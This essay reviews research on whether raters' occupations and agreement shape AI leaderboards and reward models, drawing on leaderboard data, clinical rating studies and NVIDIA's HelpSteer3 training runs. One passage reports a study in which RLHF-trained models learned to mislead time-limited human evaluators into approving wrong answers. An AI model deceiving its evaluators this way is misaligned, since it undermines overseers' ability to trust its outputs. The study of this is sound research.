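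Scale fixes Llama 4 Maverick's score at 1,000 in both rankings and scores every other model relative to it. If engineers disliked Llama more than other people did, every other model's score would be higher in the engineers' ranking. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Gu and colleagues single out the Claude 4.5 family. Still, because of this possible effect, comparing the gaps between models within each ranking is more reliable than comparing one model's score across the two.

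Gu and colleagues count people in data, IT and cybersecurity as "non-experts". Many of them write code, so the comparison may understate how much engineers differ from people who don't program.

Engineers might prefer Claude's code because they notice flaws that others miss, as the skill theory predicts. They might also ask for different kinds of code, and a model can be better at one kind than another. Professionals wrote half of the prompts about large-scale infrastructure but only 22% of those about spreadsheets and similar tools. The coding category may also cover a wide range of tasks. It accounts for 30% of the votes in this analysis, but Scale classed 12.4% of prompts as coding in its September 2025 report, so the definition or the mix of prompts must have changed.

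### Arena's expert and occupational rankings

LMArena, now called Arena, also publishes expert and occupational rankings, but it bases them on the content of the prompt rather than the voter's profession. In November 2025 it introduced Arena Expert, which Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes as a ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts with the greatest depth of reasoning and specificity. It also introduced eight occupational rankings, including ones for medicine, law, software and writing, by assigning prompts to occupational fields. A nurse who asks about a lease would therefore count towards the legal ranking.

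Arena's own help page can obscure this by saying that the expert ranking uses prompts "created by expert contributors" (Arena, 2026). People who write difficult prompts are probably more likely to be experts, as Scale's data on difficulty suggests. But a student can also produce an expert-level prompt by pasting in an exam question, and that student then votes on the answers.

If Arena's visitors resembled Scale's users, people in law and policy would cast only about 4% of the votes in Arena's legal ranking. Even if lawyers preferred one model 20 percentage points more often than everyone else did, their votes would raise that model's share in the ranking by less than one point.

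Choosing different prompts can still change a ranking considerably. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared general and expert scores for 139 models on 1 December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a general score of 1460, five points below Grok 4.1. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440. That 105-point Elo gap means Opus should beat Grok in about 65% of expert comparisons, up from 49% of general ones.

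LMArena chose this pair to show how far apart two similar models can move, and most pairs moved much less. Reasoning models typically gained 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost nine. That 24-point gap corresponds to about three percentage points in win rate.

LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. Harder prompts could produce the same pattern even with the same voters, because they give a weak model more opportunities to make a visible mistake. Two findings fit this explanation: reasoning models generally do better on expert prompts, and Scale found that reasoning helped Claude mainly on hard prompts. But reasoning can't account for everything, since the ordinary version of Opus 4.5 gained 85 points on expert prompts, while the version with extended reasoning gained only 52.

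Newer models have since replaced both Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1. In September 2026 or later, Arena's general text ranking listed Claude Fable 5 at 1506, Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at 1500. A six-point lead implies a win rate of 51%, so the general ranking barely separates these models, just as it barely separated Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1. The 105-point gap between the two older models on expert prompts cannot be assumed for the newer ones, which would need their own comparison on those prompts.

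Comparing results over time also requires care, because in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into model comparisons. Prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more often concern code. Arena found that voters in these chats favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, and it added a correction. Scale adjusts for a similar advantage. The finding suggests that the model a person was just using can affect their vote, whatever their job.

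### The effect of language

Arena's public data doesn't identify voters but does record the language of each prompt, so language is a useful comparison for the size of the profession effect. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 89,000 Arena votes in which one of two answers won, covering 52 models and 116 languages. The scores spread out far more when the researchers fitted a separate ranking for each language than when they split the votes by task, such as coding or creative writing. Grok 4 was among the top five models overall but came last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

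Some of this spread is probably noise. The researchers included groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models. In a small group, a model that wins its only two comparisons can get an extremely high score. The researchers also evaluated each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. Random groups of votes produced less spread than language groups did, which is some evidence that the spread isn't all noise, but only if the random groups were equally small.

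In the same study, five specialized rankings together "covered" 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for a single global ranking. A vote counted as covered if at least one ranking predicted it with enough confidence. The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because five rankings that guessed confidently and at random would cover about 97% of votes (31 of every 32).

A second analysis relies less on tiny groups. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided Arena votes into four groups by language and looked for the model or mixture of models that would do best against any rival. Across all the votes, this was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. When they tried to protect whichever language group fared worst, it was a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. A model that wins overall can therefore serve speakers of some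 languages poorly.

Language probably affects votes more than profession does, although these studies don't measure the two effects in the same units. An AI model that writes excellent English may write clumsy Thai, so votes may differ by language even when voters have similar tastes. Language could also account for part of Scale's result. About 35% of Showdown's prompts were in languages other than English. If some professions are more common among its users in Japan or Brazil, a model's weakness in Japanese or Portuguese could look like those professions' dislike of the model. Scale could check this by adding language to its test of profession, since it already records both.

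## Disagreement among members of one profession

Scale's analysis of votes gives each profession a single score for each AI model, which hides any disagreement within the profession. If lawyers disagree widely, a developer who hires one lawyer learns more about that person's judgment than about lawyers' judgment in general. Several research teams have measured how much members of one profession agree about AI answers, and they have usually found moderate agreement at best.

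### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, studied AI answers to people with mental health problems. They wrote prompts with mild to severe symptoms, some hinting at the problem and others stating it plainly, and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together and discussing practice ratings.

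The psychiatrists still agreed poorly, with intraclass correlations ranging from 0.087 to 0.295. The intraclass correlation here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. A common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor. In the table, 5 is always the best score, so a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
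|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

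The largest gap was on boundaries, or how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help. Rater A's scores on this factor averaged 1.69 points higher than Rater C's. Across all eight factors, A scored answers higher than C did 52% of the time and lower 15% of the time.

Jafari and colleagues emphasize that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could be fatal. Their figures mostly support this. The three scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.598 points on suicide, 0.566 on self-harm and 0.461 on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although hallucinations were marginally higher than suicide, at 0.602. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. But the difference between topics is modest. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 differ from their mean by an average of 0.44 points,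 and scores of 3, 4 and 5 by 0.67, so the psychiatrists were usually within a point or two of each other even on suicide.

Low correlations can also exaggerate disagreement when the answers are similar in quality. Most answers scored near the top of the scale for harm, so there was little variation for the psychiatrists to agree on. The correlations also treat it as disagreement when one psychiatrist is consistently stricter than another by the same amount, though this doesn't affect which of two answers each prefers.

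Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. If C had instead compared random pairs of these answers, both would have had a 2 about 85% of the time, and C would have had to choose between them on other grounds. A reward model trained on the psychiatrists' pairwise choices might therefore reflect much less of their dispute about boundaries than the 1.69-point gap suggests.

### Principled disagreement or personal habit

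After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three clinical outlooks. Rater A put safety first and generally passed an answer that avoided active harm, even if it did little to help. Rater B cared most about whether the person would stay engaged and seek help, and worried that someone might close the chat after a safe but cold reply. Rater C emphasized cultural context, because an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another. Rater C also wanted chatbots to state their limits clearly.

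Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better measurement could not resolve it. The best evidence is Rater C's reported rule about boundaries, which was to give a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, which explains C's long run of 2s. Rater A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. Both positions are reasonable, and neither psychiatrist would defend the 3 that comes from averaging a 4 and a 2.

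The rubric itself may have caused part of this dispute. It defines a 2 as an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Raters could give it a 4 for the referral or a 2 for the missing disclaimer. Asking about the referral and the disclaimer in separate yes-or-no questions would probably bring the scores closer together, even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about whether disclaimers matter.

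The researchers also cite a negative value of Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored boundaries high, others scored them low. But a constant gap between raters can also make alpha negative. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is negative because they differ on every answer, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would sometimes match. Yet neither rater's scores fall when the other's rise. Rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A scored 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so knowing A's score barely helps predict C's.

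A more serious problem with the account of Rater C's outlook is that Jafari and colleagues read the harm scores backwards. Their rubric makes 5 the safest score, so C's high scores mean that C saw the least danger, while B saw the most. The paper treats C's scores as a sign that C saw the most danger, which would fit with C's strictness elsewhere. C could still have a coherent view, for example that the answers were safe but impersonal, but it would differ from the one in the paper.

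Even without these problems, a sample of three psychiatrists can't show whether their disagreements come from schools of thought or personal habits. Only one psychiatrist represents each outlook, so any personal habit of Rater C looks like a feature of culturally informed psychiatry. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have been finding reasons for scores they had already given. All three also listed the same "biopsychosocial" orientation in their professional profiles, so their formal training doesn't separate them as the interviews do.

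A stronger test would have perhaps 30 psychiatrists declare their outlook before rating and score some answers twice. The claim about clinical schools would be much more convincing if psychiatrists with the same outlook agreed more with one another than with the rest, and if each gave similar scores the second time. The researchers call their result an existence proof and want other panels to repeat the study.

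### Agreement in 44 occupations

Psychiatry might be unusual, because nobody can check an answer about suicide against a known solution. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test, covers a much wider range of work, with tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Others in the same occupation then compared a person's finished work with an AI model's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

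Two professionals who graded the same piece of AI work from their own occupation agreed 70.8% of the time, so matching graders to their occupation doesn't ensure near-unanimous verdicts. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, who were not hired for expertise in a field, agreed slightly more often, at 72.6%. The tasks were very different, so this doesn't show that professionals are less reliable.

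If each grader had only two choices and picked each half the time, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be (0.708 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.42. But Patwardhan and colleagues allowed ties and gave half credit when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner. If 20% of verdicts were ties and the rest split evenly, chance agreement would be 52% and kappa 0.39. If there were no ties but the human work won 70% of the time, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa 0.30. The balanced two-way case gives the highest possible kappa, so the true figure is probably lower than 0.42.

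Graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to be preferred. As models improve, professionals may agree less often about which piece of work is better, even if their standards don't change.

Software maintainers, who decide which code changes a project accepts, can also judge the same change differently. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers approved only 68% of a set of human-written reference fixes that the projects had originally accepted. Some rejections may reflect standards that had changed since then, but others are probably disagreements between reviewers.

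### Physicians, clinicians and copy-editors

HealthBench, another OpenAI test, provides a larger sample from one profession. Physicians judged whether an AI model's answer to a health question met a specific criterion, such as seeking necessary context. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Each case combined an answer with one criterion, and nearly all had exactly two judges. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

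Physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases. They judged criteria to be met 77% of the time overall, and two physicians who assigned verdicts at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.36. HealthBench reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, apparently using a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight.

Unlike the three psychiatrists, these physicians showed few consistent differences in severity. Only 2.4% of the variation in labels came from some physicians being stricter than others, and 15.8% came from some criteria being harder to meet. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to disagreement about particular cases and to chance. That overstates the disagreement. Their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between answers that both physicians recognized.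 The 22.5% rate of splits implies that disagreement about the same case accounts for roughly 60% of all the variation. Because differences in strictness account for so little, a developer couldn't remove much of this disagreement by adjusting each physician's average.

Missing information seems to cause some of the disagreements. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases without uncertainty. When the medical question had no settled answer, they disagreed on only 13.4%. This may be because physicians can agree that an answer should admit real medical uncertainty, but fill gaps in a patient's story differently. Rater B in the psychiatry study described filling such gaps and noted that another rater might imagine a different patient.

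*ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers, and its results support the same conclusion. Difficult cases often involved plausible answers that left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A clearer prompt or criterion might therefore reduce disagreement more cheaply than recruiting a different kind of doctor.

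HealthBench can't establish whether physicians in different specialties judge answers differently. Borgohain and Mariathas grouped the questions by specialty, such as eye disease and family medicine, and found no significant difference in disagreement rates between any two groups. They had to infer each physician's own specialty from the questions that person graded. Using this weak measure, they found no sign that judging within one's specialty affected disagreement.

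Clinicians can agree well on some questions about emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 on how much replies soothed a user and 0.69 on how much they reframed the problem. The poor agreement among the three psychiatrists is not typical of every judgment about mental health, although two experts are an even smaller sample than three.

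Writers and editors also agree on some questions and not on others. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors judged whether articles and short answers were "slop", a term for generic, low-quality text that seems to come from AI. Each pair of editors agreed about as often as chance would predict (kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11). But when they marked faulty passages in the news articles, between 64% and 80% of one editor's marks overlapped with another's.

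Kappa was probably low because the editors noticed similar faults but disagreed about how many a text needed to count as slop. The rarity of slop, which the researchers suggest as the cause, explains little because the editors called 36% of the texts slop on average. A second statistic, less sensitive to uneven labels, also showed weak agreement, at 0.07 to 0.21. The overlap figures only suggest that the editors noticed similar faults, since editors who mark a lot of text will overlap partly by chance.

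By contrast, the creative writers in the fiction experiment reached a kappa of 0.41 when they chose the better-written of two passages. The texts and the people were different, but the form of the question may have helped the writers agree. Raters agree on a forced choice if they rank the two passages in the same order, even if they have different cut-offs for "good" or "slop".

### How often people agree with themselves

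Researchers can estimate how much disagreement comes from random error by asking people to judge the same answers twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants from Prolific compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

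When people judged 75 comparisons a second time, they preferred the same answer in 51 of them, or 68%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to nearly 80%. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it only slightly better. They were judging what they wanted to read, so lack of expertise can't easily explain the changes.

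In a simple model, a rater who prefers answer A but picks B by mistake a fifth of the time, as in the earlier example of random error, would make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two raters with the same preferences and error rate would also agree 68% of the time. Professionals in an occupation could therefore disagree on about 30% of pairs, as in GDPval, even if they all wanted the same thing.

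This doesn't prove that GDPval's graders wanted the same thing. A professional who spends an hour on a comparison may be more consistent than someone choosing between chatbot answers in a half-hour session. Consistency also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. The right baseline for GDPval would be how often its own graders make the same choice when they repeat a comparison.

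Professionals can also be inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and repeated only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the physicians' disagreement reflects lasting differences of opinion.

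Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to rescore business proposals about three months after their first evaluation. The pool consisted of three specialists in language processing and six IT professionals. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of rescored items, but these percentages are exact eighths, so it could be as few as eight. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how often experts' judgments shift than of the fact that they can.

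The nine experts also wrote down the criteria they used. The researchers adapted a small language model to imitate each expert, first with information about the expert's background and then with the criteria added. Adding the criteria made the model's predictions of the scores worse for seven experts and better for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The small model may also have made poor use of the criteria, or the experts, who wrote them after scoring, may have described standards they hadn't applied. That last possibility is another reason to be cautious about the psychiatrists' interviews.

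### Comparing professions with the spread inside them

Researchers can learn little from a gap between two professions until they know how much members of each profession differ from one another. Suppose four lawyers and four engineers each judge thousands of pairs of answers, and a researcher counts how often each person picks the more cautious answer. The table shows two possible results.

| | Lawyers | Engineers | Gap between averages | Variation due to occupation |
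|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide spread | 35%, 50%, 70%, 85% | 25%, 40%, 60%, 75% | 10 points | 6% |
| Narrow spread | 58%, 59%, 61%, 62% | 48%, 49%, 51%, 52% | 10 points | 91% |

The lawyers average 60% and the engineers 50% in both rows. With the wide spread, the variance within each profession is 362.5 and the variance between the two averages is 25, so occupation accounts for 25/387.5, or 6%, of the variation. With the narrow spread, the variance within each profession is 2.5, so occupation accounts for 25/27.5, or 91%. Knowing that someone is a lawyer therefore helps predict their choices when the spread is narrow, but hardly helps when it is wide.

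The spread also determines how many people a study needs. With the wide spread and four people from each profession, the standard error of the gap is about 13 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 29 people from each profession for a 10-point gap to be twice its standard error. Collecting more labels from the same eight people wouldn't help, because it would only measure those eight more precisely.

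*GRASP* (2023) uses ratings of the same items to measure how well members of a group agree with one another and how well they agree with outsiders. It divides the first measure by the second to get a "group association index". A value above 1 suggests that the group matters. If lawyers had a kappa of 0.42 among themselves and 0.40 with engineers, the index would be 1.05, a weak sign of a professional view. If their kappa with engineers were 0.21, the index would be 2. GDPval supplies only the within-group measure, because its graders judged only work from their own occupation.

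Ignoring individual differences can make group effects look more certain than they are. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed ratings of hateful and offensive text using a statistical model that gave every rater a personal baseline. In two datasets, no rater characteristic, such as age, gender or education, had a clear overall effect. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets, without personal baselines, had found such effects. Some differences remained for particular kinds of text. For example, the number of hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. The statistical method shrinks weak effects towards zero, so it may have missed small overall differences.

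This is a useful warning about method, but it isn't evidence about lawyers and engineers. One of the two datasets has an "occupation" variable, but it records employment status, such as working full-time, not trade. The same caution applies to the repeated votes in Scale's data.

If occupation explains as little as in the wide-spread example, hiring by trade would be a poor way to control what a small pool of raters prefers. A developer who hired one lawyer could get someone who picks the cautious answer 35% or 85% of the time, and the choice of lawyer would matter more than the choice between a lawyer and an engineer. Recruiting several people from each trade and testing each one on sample comparisons would make more sense, especially for a pool as concentrated as Anthropic's early one.

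In a large pool, by contrast, individual differences tend to cancel out, but a difference between the professions' averages remains. Replacing 1,000 engineers with 1,000 lawyers would still raise the share of cautious choices by ten points, and a reward model could learn that shift even though occupation explained only 6% of the variation between people. A developer needs to know both the size of the gap and the share of variation, because they measure different things.

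How much raters disagree within a profession, relative to disagreement between professions, will also vary with the material. If the skill theory is right, occupation should matter more when an answer contains an error that only a trained person would notice. On tone or the right amount of caution, two physicians may differ as much as a physician and a lawyer. A developer could measure this ratio for each kind of comparison and pay for a particular trade only where its members agree clearly more with one another than with other raters.

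## What training runs show about specialist and general raters

A difference between two groups' labels matters to a developer only if it changes the trained model. A reward model averages over thousands of labels, which could cancel out some of the difference. Training could also magnify it, because the language model keeps moving towards whatever scores higher. Published training runs show that differences between sets of labels can have large effects, but none shows that raters' occupations caused those differences.

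### Early tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models lost only about three points of accuracy on held-out raters. They also tested the finished language models. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did.

These results suggest that the models had not simply learned the quirks of particular raters, but they are weak evidence about whether a rater's trade matters. The separate raters came from the same vendors as the original ones, and the comparison was easy, since the largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 85% of the time. A lawyer and an engineer who disagree about two good answers can still agree that both are better than a bad one. Ouyang and colleagues say that broader groups of users, and prompts on which people disagree, need more study.

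The test with held-out groups could miss even a sharp difference between trades. Suppose a fifth of the raters are lawyers who strongly prefer cautious answers. If researchers divide the pool into five groups at random, each group will contain roughly the same share of lawyers, so the reward model will predict the held-out group's choices almost as well as those of the other groups. The researchers would have to hold out the lawyers as a group to detect the difference.

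The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers, which Bai and colleagues call poor, isn't evidence that the two groups judge alike either. The crowd workers also had at least one systematic weakness, in that they often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. The reward model trained on their choices made similar mistakes. In its three most confident errors on a separate test, it favoured an impressive but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suggest that the worst of these may have another cause, because an Anthropic researcher wrote the misleading answer and the reward model had learned only from answers by AI models.

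Training can also make such errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people given only three to ten minutes to judge an answer approved incorrect answers more often after RLHF, by 24.1% on a reading test and 18.3% on a programming test. On the reading test, the training reward came from Chatbot Arena data, not from these evaluators' approval.

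Bai and colleagues also ran an experiment that would be a useful baseline for comparing trades. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score well on one reward model and used the other as an independent check. The two reward models' scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one.

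Both halves of the data came from the same pool of workers under the same instructions, so two reward models can diverge even when their raters don't differ systematically. If a language model trained on lawyers' labels behaved differently from one trained on engineers' labels, the difference would have to be larger than this divergence to count as an effect of occupation.

### NVIDIA's general and specialist pools

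NVIDIA recruited separate pools of raters for a public dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset's 40,476 comparisons, made by more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied raters for general prompts, science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) prompts, and code prompts. Translated, a translation company, supplied raters for prompts in 13 languages other than English.

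Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers, rating one as slightly better, better or much better than the other and explaining their choice in a sentence or two. NVIDIA then trained reward models on different parts of the data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench mostly tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer higher than a subtly wrong one. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs of answers on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

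| Training labels | Comparisons | Entry requirement for raters | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specialist requirement | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| All four | 40,476 | As above | 78.5% | 68.9% |

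The specialist labels had no consistent advantage. Labels from software engineers produced the best of the four single-pool scores on JudgeBench and the worst on RM-Bench. Leaving any one of the three English-language pools out of the full dataset lowered the RM-Bench score by one to two points and raised the JudgeBench score by about as much. These changes were similar whether the missing labels came from general raters or specialists.

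The general and STEM pools are the most closely matched. Raters in both worked for Scale AI, judged prompts from the same collection of real chatbot conversations and came from almost the same mix of countries, with 57% and 59% in the United States. The reward model trained on STEM labels used about a quarter as many comparisons. It scored 1.3 points higher on RM-Bench and 0.8 points lower on JudgeBench, where the gap was three answers out of 350. Either each specialist label was more informative, or the general pool had more labels than training required. Training reward models on equal numbers of labels from each pool would distinguish between these explanations.

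Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters, because NVIDIA gave each pool different prompts. STEM raters used words related to correctness in 62% of their explanations, compared with 49% for general raters. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since factual accuracy matters more in a physics answer than in a short story. But scientific training might also lead raters to mention correctness more often, and separating the two explanations would require giving both pools the same prompts.

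The project's rules may also have made the pools more alike. All the raters had long written guidelines and could search the web to check claims, which would help a general rater catch some errors a specialist would notice unaided. NVIDIA told raters to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset leaves out some of the most relevant cases.

### How NVIDIA's cleaning removed disagreement

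The four pools reached weighted kappas between 0.86 and 0.90, far above the agreement that other studies found among physicians or psychiatrists. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control, and the way they processed the labels. For each pair, they kept only the three ratings that agreed most with one another, and they dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points.

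Suppose five raters compare two answers about a chemical reaction, with positive numbers favouring answer B. Three prefer B because it reads well, and give scores of 1, 2 and 2. The other two notice that B's equation is wrong and give −2 and −3. NVIDIA's procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2 and discards the scores from the two raters who noticed the error, so the dataset records close agreement that B is better.

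This kind of cleaning is reasonable for a developer who wants to remove careless ratings. But it also removes principled minority views and hides how much people in each pool disagreed. A researcher would need the discarded ratings to compare differences between the pools with disagreement within each pool.

### Two vendors with different habits

The distribution of combined ratings differed by vendor. In the three pools that Scale AI managed, it had two peaks, one near "better" for each answer. In Translated's pool, it had a single peak near zero, where raters saw little difference between the answers.

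Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to make stronger judgments. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave less difference between good and bad models. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when users may have asked simpler questions in languages other than English.

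The source of the prompts can't be the whole explanation. Ratings in an earlier NVIDIA dataset that also used ShareGPT had a single peak near zero, which fits the second explanation. But the code prompts came from ShareGPT too, and their ratings had two peaks. Coding questions may still produce clearer winners than other ShareGPT questions.

A vendor's rating habits can also affect training. Anthropic counted every comparison equally, but NVIDIA's method leaves out ties and counts "much better" three times as much as "slightly better". In a mixed dataset, a vendor whose raters hedge would therefore have less influence per comparison than one whose raters are decisive, even if both groups always chose the same answers. A developer who compared "Scale's engineers" with "Translated's linguists" could mistake this effect for a difference between professions.

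### How a preference for length grew in training

On RM-Bench's coding questions, the reward model trained on software engineers' labels scored 65.5%, while the one trained on labels from people chosen for their languages scored 66.8%. The engineers' instructions may explain this surprising result. NVIDIA asked them to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmark rewards only correctness, so they may have judged well by a standard it doesn't measure.

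The engineers also favoured longer answers. The answers they preferred were 19.4% longer on average than those they rejected, compared with 8.7% in the general pool, 10.6% in STEM and 3.6% in the multilingual pool. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting. On these, the reward model trained on the engineers' labels was right only 52.2% of the time, barely better than chance. When the correct answer was longer or had more formatting, the model was right 94.0% of the time. The multilingual reward model scored 80.0% on the first kind of pair and 86.5% on the second.

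NVIDIA then trained language models with two of its reward models, one built from the three English-language pools and one from the multilingual pool. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests, the original language model's answers averaged 3,790 characters. The average rose to 13,133 after training with the English reward model and fell to 3,607 after training with the multilingual one.

One published example, a request for a folk tune in text notation, shows the difference. The model trained with the multilingual reward model wrote a tune and a short explanation. The one trained with the English reward model also wrote a guide to the notation, a list of software and five tips for composing.

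In the English data, preferred answers were between 9% and 19% longer than rejected ones, but the trained model's answers became more than three times as long. A modest tendency in the labels can therefore become much stronger in the trained model. The raters' guidelines had even favoured the shorter answer when two were tied.

Despite its long answers, the English-trained model improved from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The model trained with the multilingual reward model scored 69.8. However, AI models graded these answers, and AI graders often favour long ones.

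The experiment doesn't show that the English-language raters alone caused this growth, because the two language models also trained on different prompts, for different numbers of steps (430 and 90) and with different learning rates. It is good evidence that the choice of dataset and training settings, of which the raters are one part, can greatly change a model.

### Adapting public votes to specialist prompts

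A developer may be able to get some of the benefit of specialist labels without collecting many of them. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, started with 155,577 votes by Arena's visitors and a smaller target dataset from the field they wanted to serve. They trained a reward model on the votes and calculated how a small change in each vote's weight would affect the model's performance on the target dataset. They then gave more weight to votes that improved performance and less to votes that reduced it, and repeated the process.

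One target was a set of 6,796 STEM comparisons, with another 6,796 for testing. Ordinary training on the Arena votes gave an average penalty, or log loss, of 0.6631 on the test comparisons. Giving each answer a 50% chance would score 0.693, so the reward model had learned very little about this target from the public votes. Reweighting reduced the loss to 0.5572, which is equivalent to giving the preferred answer a 57% chance each time, up from 52%.

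The public votes thus contained useful information that equal weighting had obscured. The method could have improved the score by giving more weight to mathematical and technical prompts, so the result doesn't show that some voters thought like scientists. A simpler version that set the weights using only the text of the prompts and answers worked about as well.

The target also differed from the Arena votes in its prompts and source of labels. Some of its comparisons came from HelpSteer3's STEM and code raters, while others compared mathematical solutions by correctness rather than a specialist's taste.

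The study's second target, "Expert", consisted of votes on Arena's expert prompts, not votes by experts. Reweighting improved performance here too, but with the full set of votes, too many rounds of adjustment led to overfitting on the target examples.

In a third experiment, Driss and colleagues varied the number of available STEM comparisons and tested using them as ordinary training data, as a guide for setting weights, or as both. At every dataset size, the best result came from using just 250 comparisons to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data. A small specialist dataset can therefore help a developer choose among cheaper labels, but using it this way didn't replace training directly on specialist data.

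Another comparison in the study comes close to changing only the labeller, though one labeller was an AI model. Gemini 3 Flash judged the same pairs of answers as Arena's visitors and chose the same winner 68% of the time. A reward model trained on 45,000 human votes predicted votes on expert prompts better than one trained on 110,000 of Gemini's choices. Both training sets were random samples from the same collection, so differences in prompts can't easily explain the result.

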